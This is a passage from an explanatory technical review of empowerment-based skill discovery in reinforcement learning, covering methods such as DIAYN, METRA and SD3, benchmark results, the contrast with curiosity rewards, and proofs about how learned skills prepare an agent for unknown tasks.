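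They solve this by making the discriminator depend on which set of skills it is evaluating. A set of skills is a neural network with thousands of parameters, too many to use as an input, so they vary one parameter at a time and train a separate discriminator and critic for each one. The critics estimate how a small change to each parameter would affect the mutual information, and the algorithm then updates all the parameters together.

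In a simple two-dimensional room, Levy and colleagues' agent learned skills worth 8.0 nats, equivalent to about 3,000 distinct skills. VIC reached 4.1 nats, or about 60 skills, while DIAYN and CSF both scored −0.4, a valid but uninformative lower bound. A fairer comparison is with a version of Levy and colleagues' method that differed only in giving the discriminator no information about the skill set. That version also reached 4.1 nats in the room. When the agent received the room as an image, it reached 2.1 nats, compared with 5.7 for the full method.

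These results suggest that poor estimation did hold back the earlier methods, at least in small worlds. But each skill lasted only seven actions, and the method needs a discriminator for each parameter, which takes a lot of computation for larger robots. It also needs a model of how the world responds to actions, so that the agent can test thousands of slightly different skill sets without running them all in the actual environment.

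*Latent-Predictive Empowerment* reduces that last requirement. The agent learns to predict a short summary of the next observation instead of the whole observation. The method counts how many action sequences lead to different summaries, then subtracts a penalty when sequences it counted as different end in the same state.

One test used a coloured grid, similar to a QR code, in which every pixel changed after each action. Predicting the next image exactly was impossible, but the agent only needed to predict where it and an object would be. It learned 6.5 nats of skills, compared with 6.0 for a method with a perfect simulator and 3.2 for one that tried to learn a simulator. Because the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance, the approach works only over short horizons.

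Levy and colleagues addressed long horizons earlier in *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023). Each skill is a target position inside a box around the agent. The agent practises reaching targets in and just outside the box, and the algorithm resizes the box to fit what the agent can reach. A higher-level policy uses these targets as its actions and learns a larger box of its own. If every skill can take ten actions from the level below, three levels of skills cover 1,000 basic actions.

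An ant with four levels of policies learned to reach targets across an area of 800 by 800 units, and the longest trips took over 13 minutes. Levy and colleagues compare this with the areas reported in the original papers for DIAYN (4 by 4) and DADS (30 by 30). The comparison favours their method because the researchers chose to define targets only by the position of the ant's body. The boxes of targets also cannot grow past walls, so the method fails in a maze.

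### Benchmark results

Comparisons like these are hard to interpret because each paper uses its own tasks. In 2021, Laskin and colleagues published a common test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. An agent trains for 2 million steps without a task reward, then has 100,000 steps to learn each of 12 tasks. There are four tasks each for a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a robot arm. In 2023, Park and colleagues still described methods that explore without learning skills as the leaders on such benchmarks.

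Xiao and colleagues ran 13 methods on it with ten random seeds each. The table gives the average score over the four tasks for each robot, calculated from their results. Scores are comparable within a column but not between columns.

| Pre-training | Walker | Quadruped | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 628 | 254 | 100 |
| Random network distillation | 648 | 605 | 100 |
| DIAYN | 446 | 517 | 18 |
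| METRA | 652 | 353 | 143 |
| CIC | 738 | 583 | 154 |
| BeCL | 708 | 720 | 135 |
| SD3 | 723 | 687 | 149 |

Pre-training with skill discovery can make an agent perform worse. Compared with no pre-training, DIAYN doubled the quadruped's score, but it lowered the walker's score and cut the arm's to less than a fifth. CIC, BeCL and SD3, the three methods at the bottom of the table, beat no pre-training on every robot. All three encourage exploration as well as distinguishable skills. CIC rewards varied movement between states, and BeCL trains a network to tell behaviours apart in a way that also spreads them out. SD3 is Xiao and colleagues' own method.

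SD3 learns how often each skill visits each state, and rewards a skill for going where the others don't. The reward is

$$r = \log_2 \frac{\lambda\, d_z(s)}{\lambda\, d_z(s)\, p(z) + \sum_{z' \neq z} d_{z'}(s)\, p(z')}$$

where $d_z(s)$ is the share of time that skill $z$ spends in state $s$. With four skills, a state that only one of them visits is worth 2 bits, whatever the value of $\lambda$. If all four visit it equally, it is worth nothing when $\lambda = 1$ but 0.68 bits when $\lambda = 2$, so a higher value makes overlap less costly. A second reward encourages each skill to visit states it has rarely been to.

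When $\lambda = 1$, the first reward is ordinary mutual information, and SD3 did poorly on the quadruped at that setting. It did well at every tested value of $\lambda$ from 1.5 to 3. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that a policy explores better when it does not maximise mutual information exactly.

SD3 averaged 77% of the score of agents that had fully learned each task, BeCL and CIC both averaged 75%, and METRA averaged 61%. These averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. The differences between the top three are small, and Xiao and colleagues ran all the methods themselves. SD3 had a clearer advantage when they added noise during pre-training. It kept 86% of its normal score on the walker and quadruped tasks, whereas CIC kept 72%.

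METRA's low score is partly due to the test, which starts fine-tuning from one randomly chosen skill and so gives an agent little credit for having a wide range of them. A skill for travelling far in one direction may also be a bad starting point for a task like standing still.

More recent experiments have moved to harder environments, so their scores can't be placed on this scale. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues said it was unclear whether CSF would work in Craftax, an extended version of Crafter. Ji and colleagues have since tested SEE in the original Crafter, as described earlier.

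### A humanoid with 69 controls

The number of possible movements grows rapidly with the number of joints, while the share that people would find useful shrinks. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated humanoid with 69 controls. DIAYN's skills did not resemble meaningful human movements. Under METRA, the arms, legs and head moved independently and apparently at random.

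RGSD starts from 20 recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. Before the humanoid moves, a network learns to assign each recording its own direction in the space of codes. The agent then trains with DIAYN's reward. If its code matches a recording, the reward trains it to imitate that recording, and if the code lies between recordings, the agent develops a new but related behaviour. The only sidestep in the data was to the right, but the agent learned to turn while sidestepping, so it could go in many directions.

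In a later task, the humanoid had to reach a goal while moving in a particular style. Only RGSD reliably produced that style. With CALM, an imitation-based method, the humanoid reached the goal but ran forwards even when instructed to move backwards or sideways.

Rho and colleagues also tried to combine the recordings with METRA, but found that rewarding distance works poorly for repeated movements. A full walking cycle returns the body to its starting pose. If the state describes the pose but not the position in the room, the start and end points on METRA's map are the same and the total reward is zero. Adding the position to the state didn't solve this, because the map then represented little else. Rewarding mutual information avoids the problem, since a discriminator can recognise walking at any point in the cycle.

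### What the downstream task receives

Pre-training can give the agent a single policy, a set of skills or a representation (a compact description of what it observes). A single policy is the simplest to fine-tune, and Schneider and colleagues' agents carry one over. The 2021 benchmark also reduces skill discovery to a single policy by picking one skill at random.

An agent with a menu of skills can try each one on the new task and fine-tune the best, as in Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments, or it can train a controller that selects a new skill every so often. The controller makes far fewer decisions than an agent that chooses every movement. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, controllers using skills from METRA and CSF did best at steering a humanoid to a goal and getting a half-cheetah over hurdles. With these two methods, the agent can also reach some goals without further training, since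 it only needs the code that points towards the goal on the map. But if the menu is fixed, the controller can't produce a movement that none of the skills contains.

An agent given only a pre-trained representation must still learn all its behaviour later. Levy and colleagues (2025) show why maximising empowerment can produce a good representation. If a network represents every position in a room identically, the skills "go right" and "go down" each lead to a wide spread of places, and the two skills overlap. The agent can have more distinct skills if the network represents situations differently when they respond differently to its actions. In the goal-reaching tests, agents with such a representation learned successfully, while agents with a randomly initialised one failed at every task. Agents also given the skills learned fastest.

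In the nine-cell corridor, what pre-training should pass on to the later task depends on the goal. If the goal is the left-hand end, where the agent starts, an agent with five skills already has one that stays there and can find it within five tries. An empowerment-seeking policy would first have to unlearn its walk to the middle. If the goal is the right-hand end, none of the five skills reaches it, but an agent that first walks to the middle and has learned nine skills there can reach any cell.

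## How does it differ from curiosity?

A curiosity reward trains an agent to find things out, whereas empowerment trains it to seek places where its actions have varied and reliable effects. Once a curious agent has learned all it can about a place, the reward there runs out and the agent moves on. An empowerment-seeking agent gets the same reward on its thousandth visit as on its first, so it stays. Pre-training needs some of both, because an agent can't tell how much control it has in a place until it has tried its actions there.

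### The main curiosity rewards

The simplest curiosity reward is prediction error. The agent learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and it gets a reward when the model is wrong. If the model gives probabilities, one measure of the error is surprisal:

$$r = -\log_2 \hat{p}(s' \mid s, a)$$

An outcome with a predicted probability of 1/2 gives a reward of 1 bit, and one with a predicted probability of 1/16 gives 4 bits.

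Predicting every pixel of a camera image is difficult and mostly pointless. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore measures the error in a compressed description of the state, $\phi(s)$:

$$r = \lVert f(\phi(s), a) - \phi(s') \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the network that makes the prediction. The description comes from another network, which learns to infer the action from the states before and after it, as Dai, Xu and colleagues (2021) explain in *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*. The description therefore only has to retain what helps identify the action. An empowerment estimator has a decoder that makes the same inference, but it rewards the agent when the decoder is right, whereas ICM uses the inference only to filter out irrelevant detail.

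Other rewards are based on novelty, which doesn't require a model of what actions do. Where there are few enough states to count, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, use

$$r = -\log \frac{N(s)}{\sum_{\tilde{s}} N(\tilde{s})}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in state $s$. Averaged over all its visits, this reward equals the entropy of the agent's state occupancy. On the five-by-five grid from earlier, an agent that visits every cell equally often has an entropy of 4.64 bits, while an agent that stays in the centre has none.

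Random network distillation estimates novelty when there are too many states to count. It starts with a network $g$ whose weights are random and never change, then trains a second network $\hat{g}$ to copy its output:

$$r = \lVert \hat{g}(s') - g(s') \rVert^2$$

The copy is accurate for states like those the agent has often seen and poor for unfamiliar ones.

Learning progress rewards the agent for improving its model, rather than for the model's errors:

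$$r = \log_2 \hat{p}_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s, a) - \log_2 \hat{p}_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s, a)$$

If learning reduces the surprisal of an event from 3 bits to 1, the agent receives a reward of 2 bits. It receives no reward for an event that never becomes easier to predict, however surprising the event is. The idea is related to Jürgen Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity of 1991, which Salge and colleagues describe as leading the agent to avoid both the fully predictable and the purely random.

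Information gain, a close relative of learning progress, measures how much an observation changes what the agent believes about the world. Its expected value is a mutual information, so one can set it beside empowerment:

$$\text{information gain} = I(\Theta; S' \mid s, a) \qquad\qquad \text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for whatever the agent doesn't know about how the world works. Information gain is how much the agent will learn about the world from the next state, and empowerment is the most that could be learned from that state about the agent's own action. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, treats both as ways of seeking variety under a constraint. For empowerment, the constraint is that the agent's actions determine which outcome it gets.

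### A screen, a dead end and a key

Suppose an agent in a small maze can move in four directions, wait, or pick up and put down an object. Four corridors meet at a junction, where a key lies on the floor. One corridor ends at a screen that shows one of 16 images, chosen at random at each step, and another is a dead end.

The agent has taken about 1,000 steps, 400 of them in front of the screen and 200 at the junction. It has just entered the last cell of the dead end for the first time. It had predicted a 50% chance that a wall would block the way.

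| Reward | Screen | Dead end | Junction with key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (surprisal) | 4 bits, every time | 1 bit, once | 0 |
| Novelty (visit counts) | 5.3 bits | 10.0 bits, falling with each visit | 2.3 bits |
| Learning progress | about 0 | 1 bit, once | 0 |
| One-step empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2.6 bits |

If prediction error is the reward, the agent should go to the screen and stay there, because no amount of learning will help it predict the next image. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. An agent rewarded for novelty or learning progress favours the dead end, at least until the dead end becomes familiar.

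Empowerment is highest at the junction, where the six actions have six different results. In front of the screen, the agent can only leave or stay, as in the dead end. The changing images add nothing to its empowerment because its actions don't affect them.

Rewarding novelty also fails if the screen has enough images. With 16 images, the agent has seen each about 25 times. With a million, nearly every image is new, so the screen gives the same 10 bits as the first visit to the dead end. By the agent's tenth visit, the dead end gives only 6.7 bits, while the screen still gives about 10. Random network distillation has the same weakness, because the copying network can learn 16 images but not a million. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) treats noise as a fundamental problem for both surprisal and novelty. It recommends rewarding learning progress instead, and suggests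 that an agent that keeps making progress needs no separate reward for novelty, because it can only keep learning by finding things its model doesn't yet capture.

There are also ways to repair prediction error. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) adds a memory of past surprises and rewards the agent only when a surprise is unlike the earlier ones. Random images soon become a familiar kind of surprise, so they stop earning reward. ICM's description of the state can leave out the screen, because the images don't help identify which action the agent took.

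Prediction error may work well unmodified in environments with little noise. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compared surprisal with learning progress across a wide range of environments. Both led to efficient exploration, especially surprisal, although learning progress is in theory better protected against noise.

### Why control requires exploration

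Because empowerment isn't designed to make an agent explore, Salge and colleagues regard it as a complement to curiosity. An agent with high empowerment in its current state has no reason to learn more, even if it knows little about the world.

This creates a circular problem for pre-training. The agent has to explore to find out what it can control, but it has no reason to explore unless it already knows there is something to control. If the agent in the maze has never tried to pick up the key, its model predicts that the action does nothing, and it estimates the junction's empowerment at 2.32 bits instead of 2.58. Trying the action once would correct the estimate, but the agent gets no reward for correcting it.

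Mantiuk and colleagues' experiments show the problem. They built a grid with ordinary floor, lava that ends the episode, and ice where the agent's moves have random results. The agent starts in a corner and has to leave through a narrow gap between walls and lava. They gave each version of the agent one kind of intrinsic reward and 10,000 steps, and ran it five times.

With information gain as the reward, the agent discovered the most states but often died, because it kept trying to learn to predict the ice and slid into the lava. With empowerment alone, it never left its starting state. With the sum of the two, it explored most of the grid, avoided places once it recognised that it couldn't control them, and discovered more states per death.

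Empowerment probably kept the agent at the start because of how the agent learned its model. Until the agent has tried an action in a state, the model treats every outcome as equally likely, so unvisited states have an estimated empowerment of zero. The starting state is the first place where the agent learns that its actions have different effects, so everywhere else looks worse.

They also tested agents that learned a model from images using the existing method DreamerV3. These agents first trained on intrinsic rewards alone in four kinds of grid, with or without dangers and with or without random changes. They then had to perform tasks in new layouts, where only the task reward counted. The experiment is small, but it includes the comparison between pre-training rewards that Schneider and colleagues' gridworld study lacked.

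Novelty and information gain did better than empowerment in predictable grids but worse in random ones. Combining empowerment with information gain generally did at least as well as either alone. In predictable grids, the empowerment agents settled in what Mantiuk and colleagues call a "comfort zone", away from walls and lava or close to the start. In random grids, they couldn't keep control by standing still, so they kept moving.

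Two details make the comparison harder to interpret. The empowerment reward looked only one step ahead and assumed that the agent chose its actions uniformly at random, so it wasn't the maximum that defines empowerment. The information-gain reward measured how far each new observation shifted the model's estimate of the current state, whereas proper information gain measures how much the model itself improves. A wall that moves at random shifts the state estimate every time, which may be why the information-gain agents became fixated on moving walls. Proper information gain would eventually fall to zero around such walls.

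### Exploring first

The circular problem also arises in robotics, where an untrained arm mostly waves about in empty space. Dai and colleagues wanted a robot to learn to lift an object, with a task reward only once the object was high enough. They measured empowerment over the object's state alone, so that the robot couldn't increase it by moving only its own body. When the arm isn't touching the object, its actions don't affect that state and its empowerment is zero. Almost all the early training data therefore shows zero empowerment, and a network can't learn from it what control looks like.

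They solved this by adding ICM's prediction error to the reward and giving it most of the weight at first. The robot sought out contact with the object because the results were hard to predict. As the empowerment estimate improved, the algorithm shifted the weight towards empowerment, which favours effects that the robot can produce reliably. To save computation, they looked only one step ahead and rewarded the influence of the robot's actual behaviour, instead of searching for the behaviour with the most influence.

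In simulation, one robot had to lift a box, a cylinder or a sphere, and another had to lift a box. Without any intrinsic reward, the first robot learned almost nothing. On all four tasks, robots trained with the combined reward learned to lift sooner and succeeded more often than those trained with ICM alone or with a reward for disagreement among several models. The advantage was larger for the cylinder and the sphere, which roll away when the robot knocks them. Only robots trained with the combined reward learned to pick up the cylinder from above, while those trained with ICM knocked it over first.

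Another test was a pick-and-place task with half the goals on the table and half in the air. Hindsight experience replay, a standard method for sparse rewards, learned faster at first but stayed at about 50% success, which a robot can reach just by pushing objects along the table. With the combined reward, three of the ten runs reached nearly 100%, which is promising but unreliable.

Becker-Ehmck, Karl and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration via Empowerment Gain*, proposed a more direct solution, which is to reward the agent for improving its estimate of empowerment rather than for having a high one. In the maze, picking up the key for the first time would earn a reward because it corrects the estimate for the junction. The dead end would also be worth a visit, since the agent doesn't yet know how little control it has there. Watching the screen would earn nothing once the agent had learned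 that its actions don't affect the images.

In simple gridworlds, an agent rewarded for empowerment gain still tried to explore everywhere, but it concentrated on places where it had more influence and avoided randomness and traps. This reward seems right for the first phase of empowerment pre-training, but little work has been done to develop it. The doctoral thesis *Latent State-Space Models for Control* (Becker-Ehmck, 2022) tested its other methods on a real drone and a robot arm, but describes the work on empowerment gain as still at a "theoretical and conceptual stage".

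In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) found a single objective that encourages both exploration and control when the agent can see only part of its world. The objective, the reverse of the novelty reward above, is to minimise the entropy of the agent's state visits, as estimated by a learned model. An agent that doesn't know what is behind it is uncertain about the state of the world, so it can lower the entropy by looking. It can then lower the entropy further by taking control of whatever is moving unpredictably.

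### Can empowerment drive exploration by itself?

Some researchers doubt that an agent maximising empowerment needs a separate incentive to explore. To control what it will sense, the agent needs an accurate model of its environment, so maximising empowerment might lead it to explore in order to improve that model. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*.

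Their agent has two networks that predict what it will sense next. One knows which action the agent took and the other doesn't. The intrinsic reward is the difference between their errors:

$$r = L_{\text{without action}} - L_{\text{with action}}$$

If the action affects the next image, knowing the action improves the prediction and the reward is high. In front of a screen showing random images, both networks predict the next image equally badly, so their errors cancel out.

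One experiment compared the empowerment agent with two others. One received a reward for novelty, meaning observations that a network compressed poorly, and the other received only the task reward. All three used the same actor-critic algorithm and had to solve gridworld tasks with a single reward at the end. The table gives the number of steps before each agent solved a task consistently, averaged over ten runs. Runs that never succeeded count as 10 million steps.

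| Task | Task reward only | With curiosity | With empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| Find a key and unlock a door | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| Find a key in a corridor and fetch a ball | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

In the three rooms, both intrinsic rewards helped a great deal, but curiosity was twice as fast as empowerment. On the locked-door task, none of the differences was statistically significant. In the corridor, the empowerment agent was slightly but significantly faster than the other two.

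The results show that an empowerment-like reward can sometimes help an agent explore, but they don't refute Salge and colleagues. The reward measures how much the agent's actual behaviour influences what it senses, so an agent that always took the same action would score zero even at the junction with the key. The reward therefore encourages the agent to explore by varying its actions, which maximising true potential empowerment would not do.

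### Combining empowerment with a task reward

Dai and colleagues and Massari and colleagues simply added an intrinsic reward to the task reward. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, worked out the mathematics of doing so. Their agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(\alpha R(s_t, a_t) + \beta \log \frac{p(a_t \mid s_{t+1}, s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\right)\right]$$

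The fraction is the probability of the action given where the agent ended up, divided by the probability that the agent would choose it. The average of its logarithm is the mutual information between the action and the next state. If $\beta$ is zero, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. If $\alpha$ is zero, the agent maximises the sum of its one-step empowerment over the future.

The probability in hindsight depends on the policy, so the reward changes as the agent learns. Leibfried and colleagues proved that each state still has a single optimal value if the task reward is bounded. One can calculate these values by running the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm inside each step of a standard method for solving Markov decision processes.

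The two signals pulled the agent in opposite directions in a gridworld where the goal was in the lower left and the states with the most options were in the upper right. Raising $\alpha$ and lowering $\beta$ moved the highest values from one area to the other.

For simulated robots, neural networks replaced the exact calculation in two versions of the method. One trained a single policy on the combined objective. The other trained a separate policy on empowerment alone, then added each state's empowerment to the task reward of soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm. With ten random seeds per task, empowerment improved early learning on three pendulum tasks. The combined objective also sped up early learning for the ant, and the added reward helped SAC with the Hopper and a humanoid.

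The combined objective beat PPO and another older algorithm on almost every task, but it did not consistently beat plain SAC, and the added reward did not always help SAC. Leibfried and colleagues say this is because a task may give high rewards in states with low empowerment, as in their gridworld.

A further reason may be that SAC already does something similar by rewarding the agent for choosing actions at random. Leibfried and colleagues show that this bonus is a special case of their empowerment bonus in which the agent learns nothing about the action from hindsight. In an open grid cell with five actions, both bonuses can reach 2.32 bits. In a dead end, SAC's bonus can still reach 2.32 bits, but the empowerment bonus cannot exceed 1 bit because four of the actions have the same result. The two differ only where actions are redundant or have noisy effects, which may be uncommon for a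 simulated robot.

Leibfried and colleagues suggested changing the balance between reward and empowerment during training, and thought that starting with empowerment might be particularly useful for an agent that has to learn several tasks. Empowerment pre-training is the extreme version of this, in which the agent trains first on empowerment alone and then on task reward alone. The robotics experiments suggest that it helps to add curiosity at the very beginning.

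### Learning to ignore what doesn't matter

So far the noise has been a problem for the reward, but it can also make learning harder by cluttering what the agent sees. An agent trained for control might learn to ignore the clutter. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, studied when this happens. They divide the features of a state into three groups:

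- Controllable features, $y$, respond to the agent's actions. In the maze, these are the positions of the agent and the key.
- Features that are uncontrollable but relevant to control, $w$, affect what the agent's actions do. A gate that opens and closes on a timer would be one.
- Irrelevant features, $e$, neither respond to the agent nor affect anything it can control. The random screen is an example.

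In mathematical terms, with a prime marking the value at the next step, the world changes according to

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = P(y' \mid y, w, a)\; P(w' \mid w)\; P(e' \mid e)$$

Only the first factor contains the action, and it doesn't contain $e$.

In mutual information skill learning, a discriminator tries to identify the agent's skill from a starting state and a later one. The paper's main theorem is that at least one of the best possible sets of skills for this ignores irrelevant features such as the screen. The proof is that the screen changes in the same way whichever skill the agent is running, so it gives no evidence about the skill, and that reacting to it doesn't let the agent reach a wider range of situations. If the screen is red half the time, for example, a skill that goes left on red and right on blue goes left as often as one that tosses a coin.

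The theorem does not rule out other optimal sets of skills that react to the screen. Suppose an agent can only step left or right, once. The skills "left" and "right" are together worth 1 bit. The skills "left on red, right on blue" and "right on red, left on blue" are also together worth 1 bit, because a discriminator that knows the screen's colour can tell which one the agent used. Bastankhah and colleagues therefore assume that, among policies with the same effects, the agent uses one whose actions depend as little as possible on the state.

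### Where the agent can go and how it got there

The discriminator needs different information about the two states it sees. Bastankhah and colleagues write it as

$$q(z \mid \phi(s_0), \psi(s_+))$$

where $\phi$ is the forward representation, which describes the starting state, and $\psi$ is the backward representation, which describes the later one.

Two states have the same forward representation if they offer the agent the same possible futures. The colour of the walls makes no difference. Swapping the buttons for jumping and crouching also makes no difference, because the character can still do both. Two states have the same backward representation if arriving in either gives the same evidence about which skill the agent used.

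A door that is randomly unlocked half the time illustrates the difference between the forward and backward representations. The agent reaches the door the same way whether or not it is locked, so both situations have the same backward representation. Their forward representations differ because the agent can only go through the door when it is unlocked.

Existing skill-learning methods generally use one representation for both purposes. Bastankhah and colleagues showed the harm in a tiny world they could solve exactly. Two states had the same possible futures, but the agent reached them by different skills. Forcing the two states to share a backward representation reduced the starting state's empowerment from 0.69 nats (1 bit) to zero.

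A useful representation also has to keep everything relevant. Bastankhah and colleagues proved that even both representations together can fail to do this. The backward representation alone is guaranteed to do it if the relevant features change deterministically, the agent can reach any two of their values from some common starting point in the same number of steps, and training uses that number of steps as its horizon.

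### Tests with added noise

Bastankhah and colleagues tested these ideas in three simulated environments. To each they added random inputs that changed gradually over time and had no effect on anything else:

| Environment | Original input | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Point moving through a maze | 2 numbers | 5 numbers |
| Ant | 29 numbers | 10 numbers |
| Robot in a kitchen | colour image, 64 by 64 pixels | colour noise, 10 by 10 pixels |

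They trained agents with METRA, the distance-based skill-learning method described earlier, then varied one input at a time and measured how much the learned representation changed. In all three environments, the representation changed at least roughly 1,000 times more with the relevant inputs than with the noise.

New agents trained on tasks using the frozen representations earned much more reward than agents that received the raw, noisy input. In the maze, a linear formula could recover the point's position from the representation almost perfectly, so the representation had left out the noise without losing the information the agent needed. It also left out kinds of noise that were absent from training, and much larger networks did not start to encode the noise.

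Two other methods for learning such representations were worse at ignoring noise. Bisimulation, which groups states by their rewards and the states that follow, was sensitive to noise that changes gradually. AC-state, which learns from existing data, failed to ignore noise that the policy collecting the data had reacted to.

The theory assumes that the agent can observe the full state and that the discriminator is perfect. It also assumes minimal representations, which distinguish two states only if doing so helps to identify the skill. The experiments suggest that this last assumption is not very restrictive in practice, since METRA does not explicitly enforce it.

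METRA, however, is an awkward choice for testing a theory about mutual information. Zheng and colleagues found that its policy doesn't maximise mutual information exactly, and performs badly when made to. METRA also rewards the agent for moving steadily in a chosen direction on its map. An agent cannot push random noise in a chosen direction, so METRA might ignore noise because of this design rather than because of something all empowerment methods share. DIAYN or SEE would make a useful comparison.

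The result also applies to learning skills, but Schneider and colleagues' pre-trained agents learn only to seek empowered states. Such agents have no discriminator to take a representation from, unless they use one to estimate empowerment. The theorem covers only noise that the agent can't affect, so a screen with a remote control would count as controllable.

### Do people explore this way?

Some evidence suggests that people look for control when they explore. In 2023, Brändle and colleagues analysed data from about 29,000 players of Little Alchemy 2, an online game in which players combine simple elements to create new objects. Players preferred to make objects that would let them create many more. This preference disappeared in a version without recognisable objects, which suggests that players relied on what they already knew about the world.

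Du and colleagues studied human exploration in the same year, and *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* cites their work as evidence that empowerment can model it very well. These findings fit Salge and colleagues' behavioural hypothesis that people without a specific goal act as if maximising empowerment. But in the alchemy game, empowerment meant the number of new objects a player could expect to make, which is simpler than channel capacity. The players also partly avoided the circular problem, because they already had a good idea of what fire and water might do.

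## Is there a proof that empowered agents adapt better to unknown tasks?

There are two partial proofs, and both concern a simpler kind of adaptation than training a neural network. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves that choosing at random among the skills with the most mutual information is the best preparation for the worst possible task. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji and colleagues) proves that in a world with a finite number of states, an agent in a more empowered state is guaranteed more reward from picking its best skill. It also proves that this guarantee fails in continuous worlds and for tasks that reward some things but not others.

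### Policies as points

Both proofs treat a policy as a point. Its coordinates are the policy's state occupancy, the share of discounted time that it spends in each state:

$$\rho^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P^\pi(s_t = s)$$

Suppose an agent starts in a hallway with a room on either side. It can go left or right, and it stays forever in whichever room it enters. It can also push a revolving door, which returns it to the hallway half the time and otherwise puts it in one of the two rooms at random. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first time step makes up 10% of the discounted time, so an agent that goes left at once spends 10% of that time in the hallway and 90% in the left room.

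| Policy | Hallway | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Go right | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Keep pushing the revolving door | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

These three points are the corners of a triangle, and every other policy's occupancy lies on or inside it. An agent that tosses a coin to choose left or right is halfway along one side, at (0.10, 0.45, 0.45). An agent that can achieve two occupancies can achieve any mixture of them by choosing randomly between the two policies at the start of each episode. With more states, the triangle becomes a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners in many dimensions. The polytope leaves out most distributions over states. For example, no policy here can spend all its time in the left room, because the agent always starts in the hallway.

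The average reward per step is a weighted sum of the coordinates, $\sum_s \rho^\pi(s)\, r(s)$, so we can picture a reward as a direction and the best policy as the achievable point furthest in that direction. In a shape with flat sides, a corner (or vertex) is always among the furthest points. If the agent gets one point for each step it spends in the left room, the best policy is to go left, which averages 0.90 points per step. If it gets the point in the hallway instead, the best policy is to keep pushing the revolving door, which averages 0.18.

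Every vertex is also the best policy for some reward. An agent with one skill for each vertex could therefore do any task perfectly by picking the right skill, as long as the reward depends only on the state.

### The skills that mutual information misses

Mutual information skill learning does not find all the vertices. The mutual information between skills and states is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each skill's occupancy from the average occupancy of all the skills:

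$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho(s \mid z) \,\|\, \rho(s))\big]$$

To maximise mutual information, an algorithm should use only the skills furthest from the average. In the hallway world, these are going left and going right, which each diverge from their average by 0.9 bits. The revolving door diverges by only 0.04 bits, so using it at all would lower the mutual information. An agent trained this way never learns to use the door, and if the task then rewards time in the hallway, its best skill gets a reward of 0.10 instead of 0.18. Allowing the agent more skills doesn't help, because the extra ones would be copies of the first two.

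Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in general. Every skill that maximises mutual information is at a vertex, and is therefore the best policy for some task. But there are normally no more distinct skills than states, because all the skills must have the same divergence from the average. In a world with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, the average has $|\mathcal{S}| - 1$ free coordinates, and the shared divergence is one more unknown. Each skill adds one equation, so $|\mathcal{S}|$ skills are enough to fix all the unknowns.

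There can be up to $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ vertices, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. A world with 25 states and five actions, like the five-by-five grid, can have at most 25 skills and about $3 \times 10^{17}$ vertices. The grid has far fewer vertices than this limit because many policies visit the same cells, but the gap between the two limits grows exponentially with the number of states.

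The limit on the number of skills assumes that no extra vertices happen to lie at exactly the same divergence. *Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Several sets of skills can then share the maximum mutual information, including sets with two nearly identical skills. Maximising mutual information does not rule out those sets, so the paper proposes a second measure that favours skills that are all well separated.

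Yang and colleagues also propose a way to find every vertex. The agent learns one skill at a time, and each new skill has to be as far as possible from every mixture of the skills it already has. The distance used is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one occupancy into the other. In the hallway world, an agent that has learned to go left and right can already produce any mixture of the two, and only a policy that uses the revolving door differs from all of them. They proved that this procedure needs only as many rounds as there are vertices, though that could still be far too many to carry out.

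### The best start for the worst task

The skills may leave out the best policy for a task, but their average can still be a good place to start learning it. Eysenbach and colleagues imagine an opponent who sees the agent's starting occupancy $\rho$ and then chooses the reward $r$ that will cause it the most trouble. The agent adapts by moving to a new occupancy $\rho^*$, and pays for two things. One is regret, the reward it misses compared with the best achievable occupancy $\rho^+$. The other is the cost of moving, which is the divergence of its new occupancy from its old one. The theorem is

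$$\min_{\rho} \max_{r} \min_{\rho^*} \Big[ \underbrace{\max_{\rho^+} \mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]}_{\text{regret}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho)}_{\text{cost of moving}} \Big] = \max_{p(z)} I(S;Z)$$

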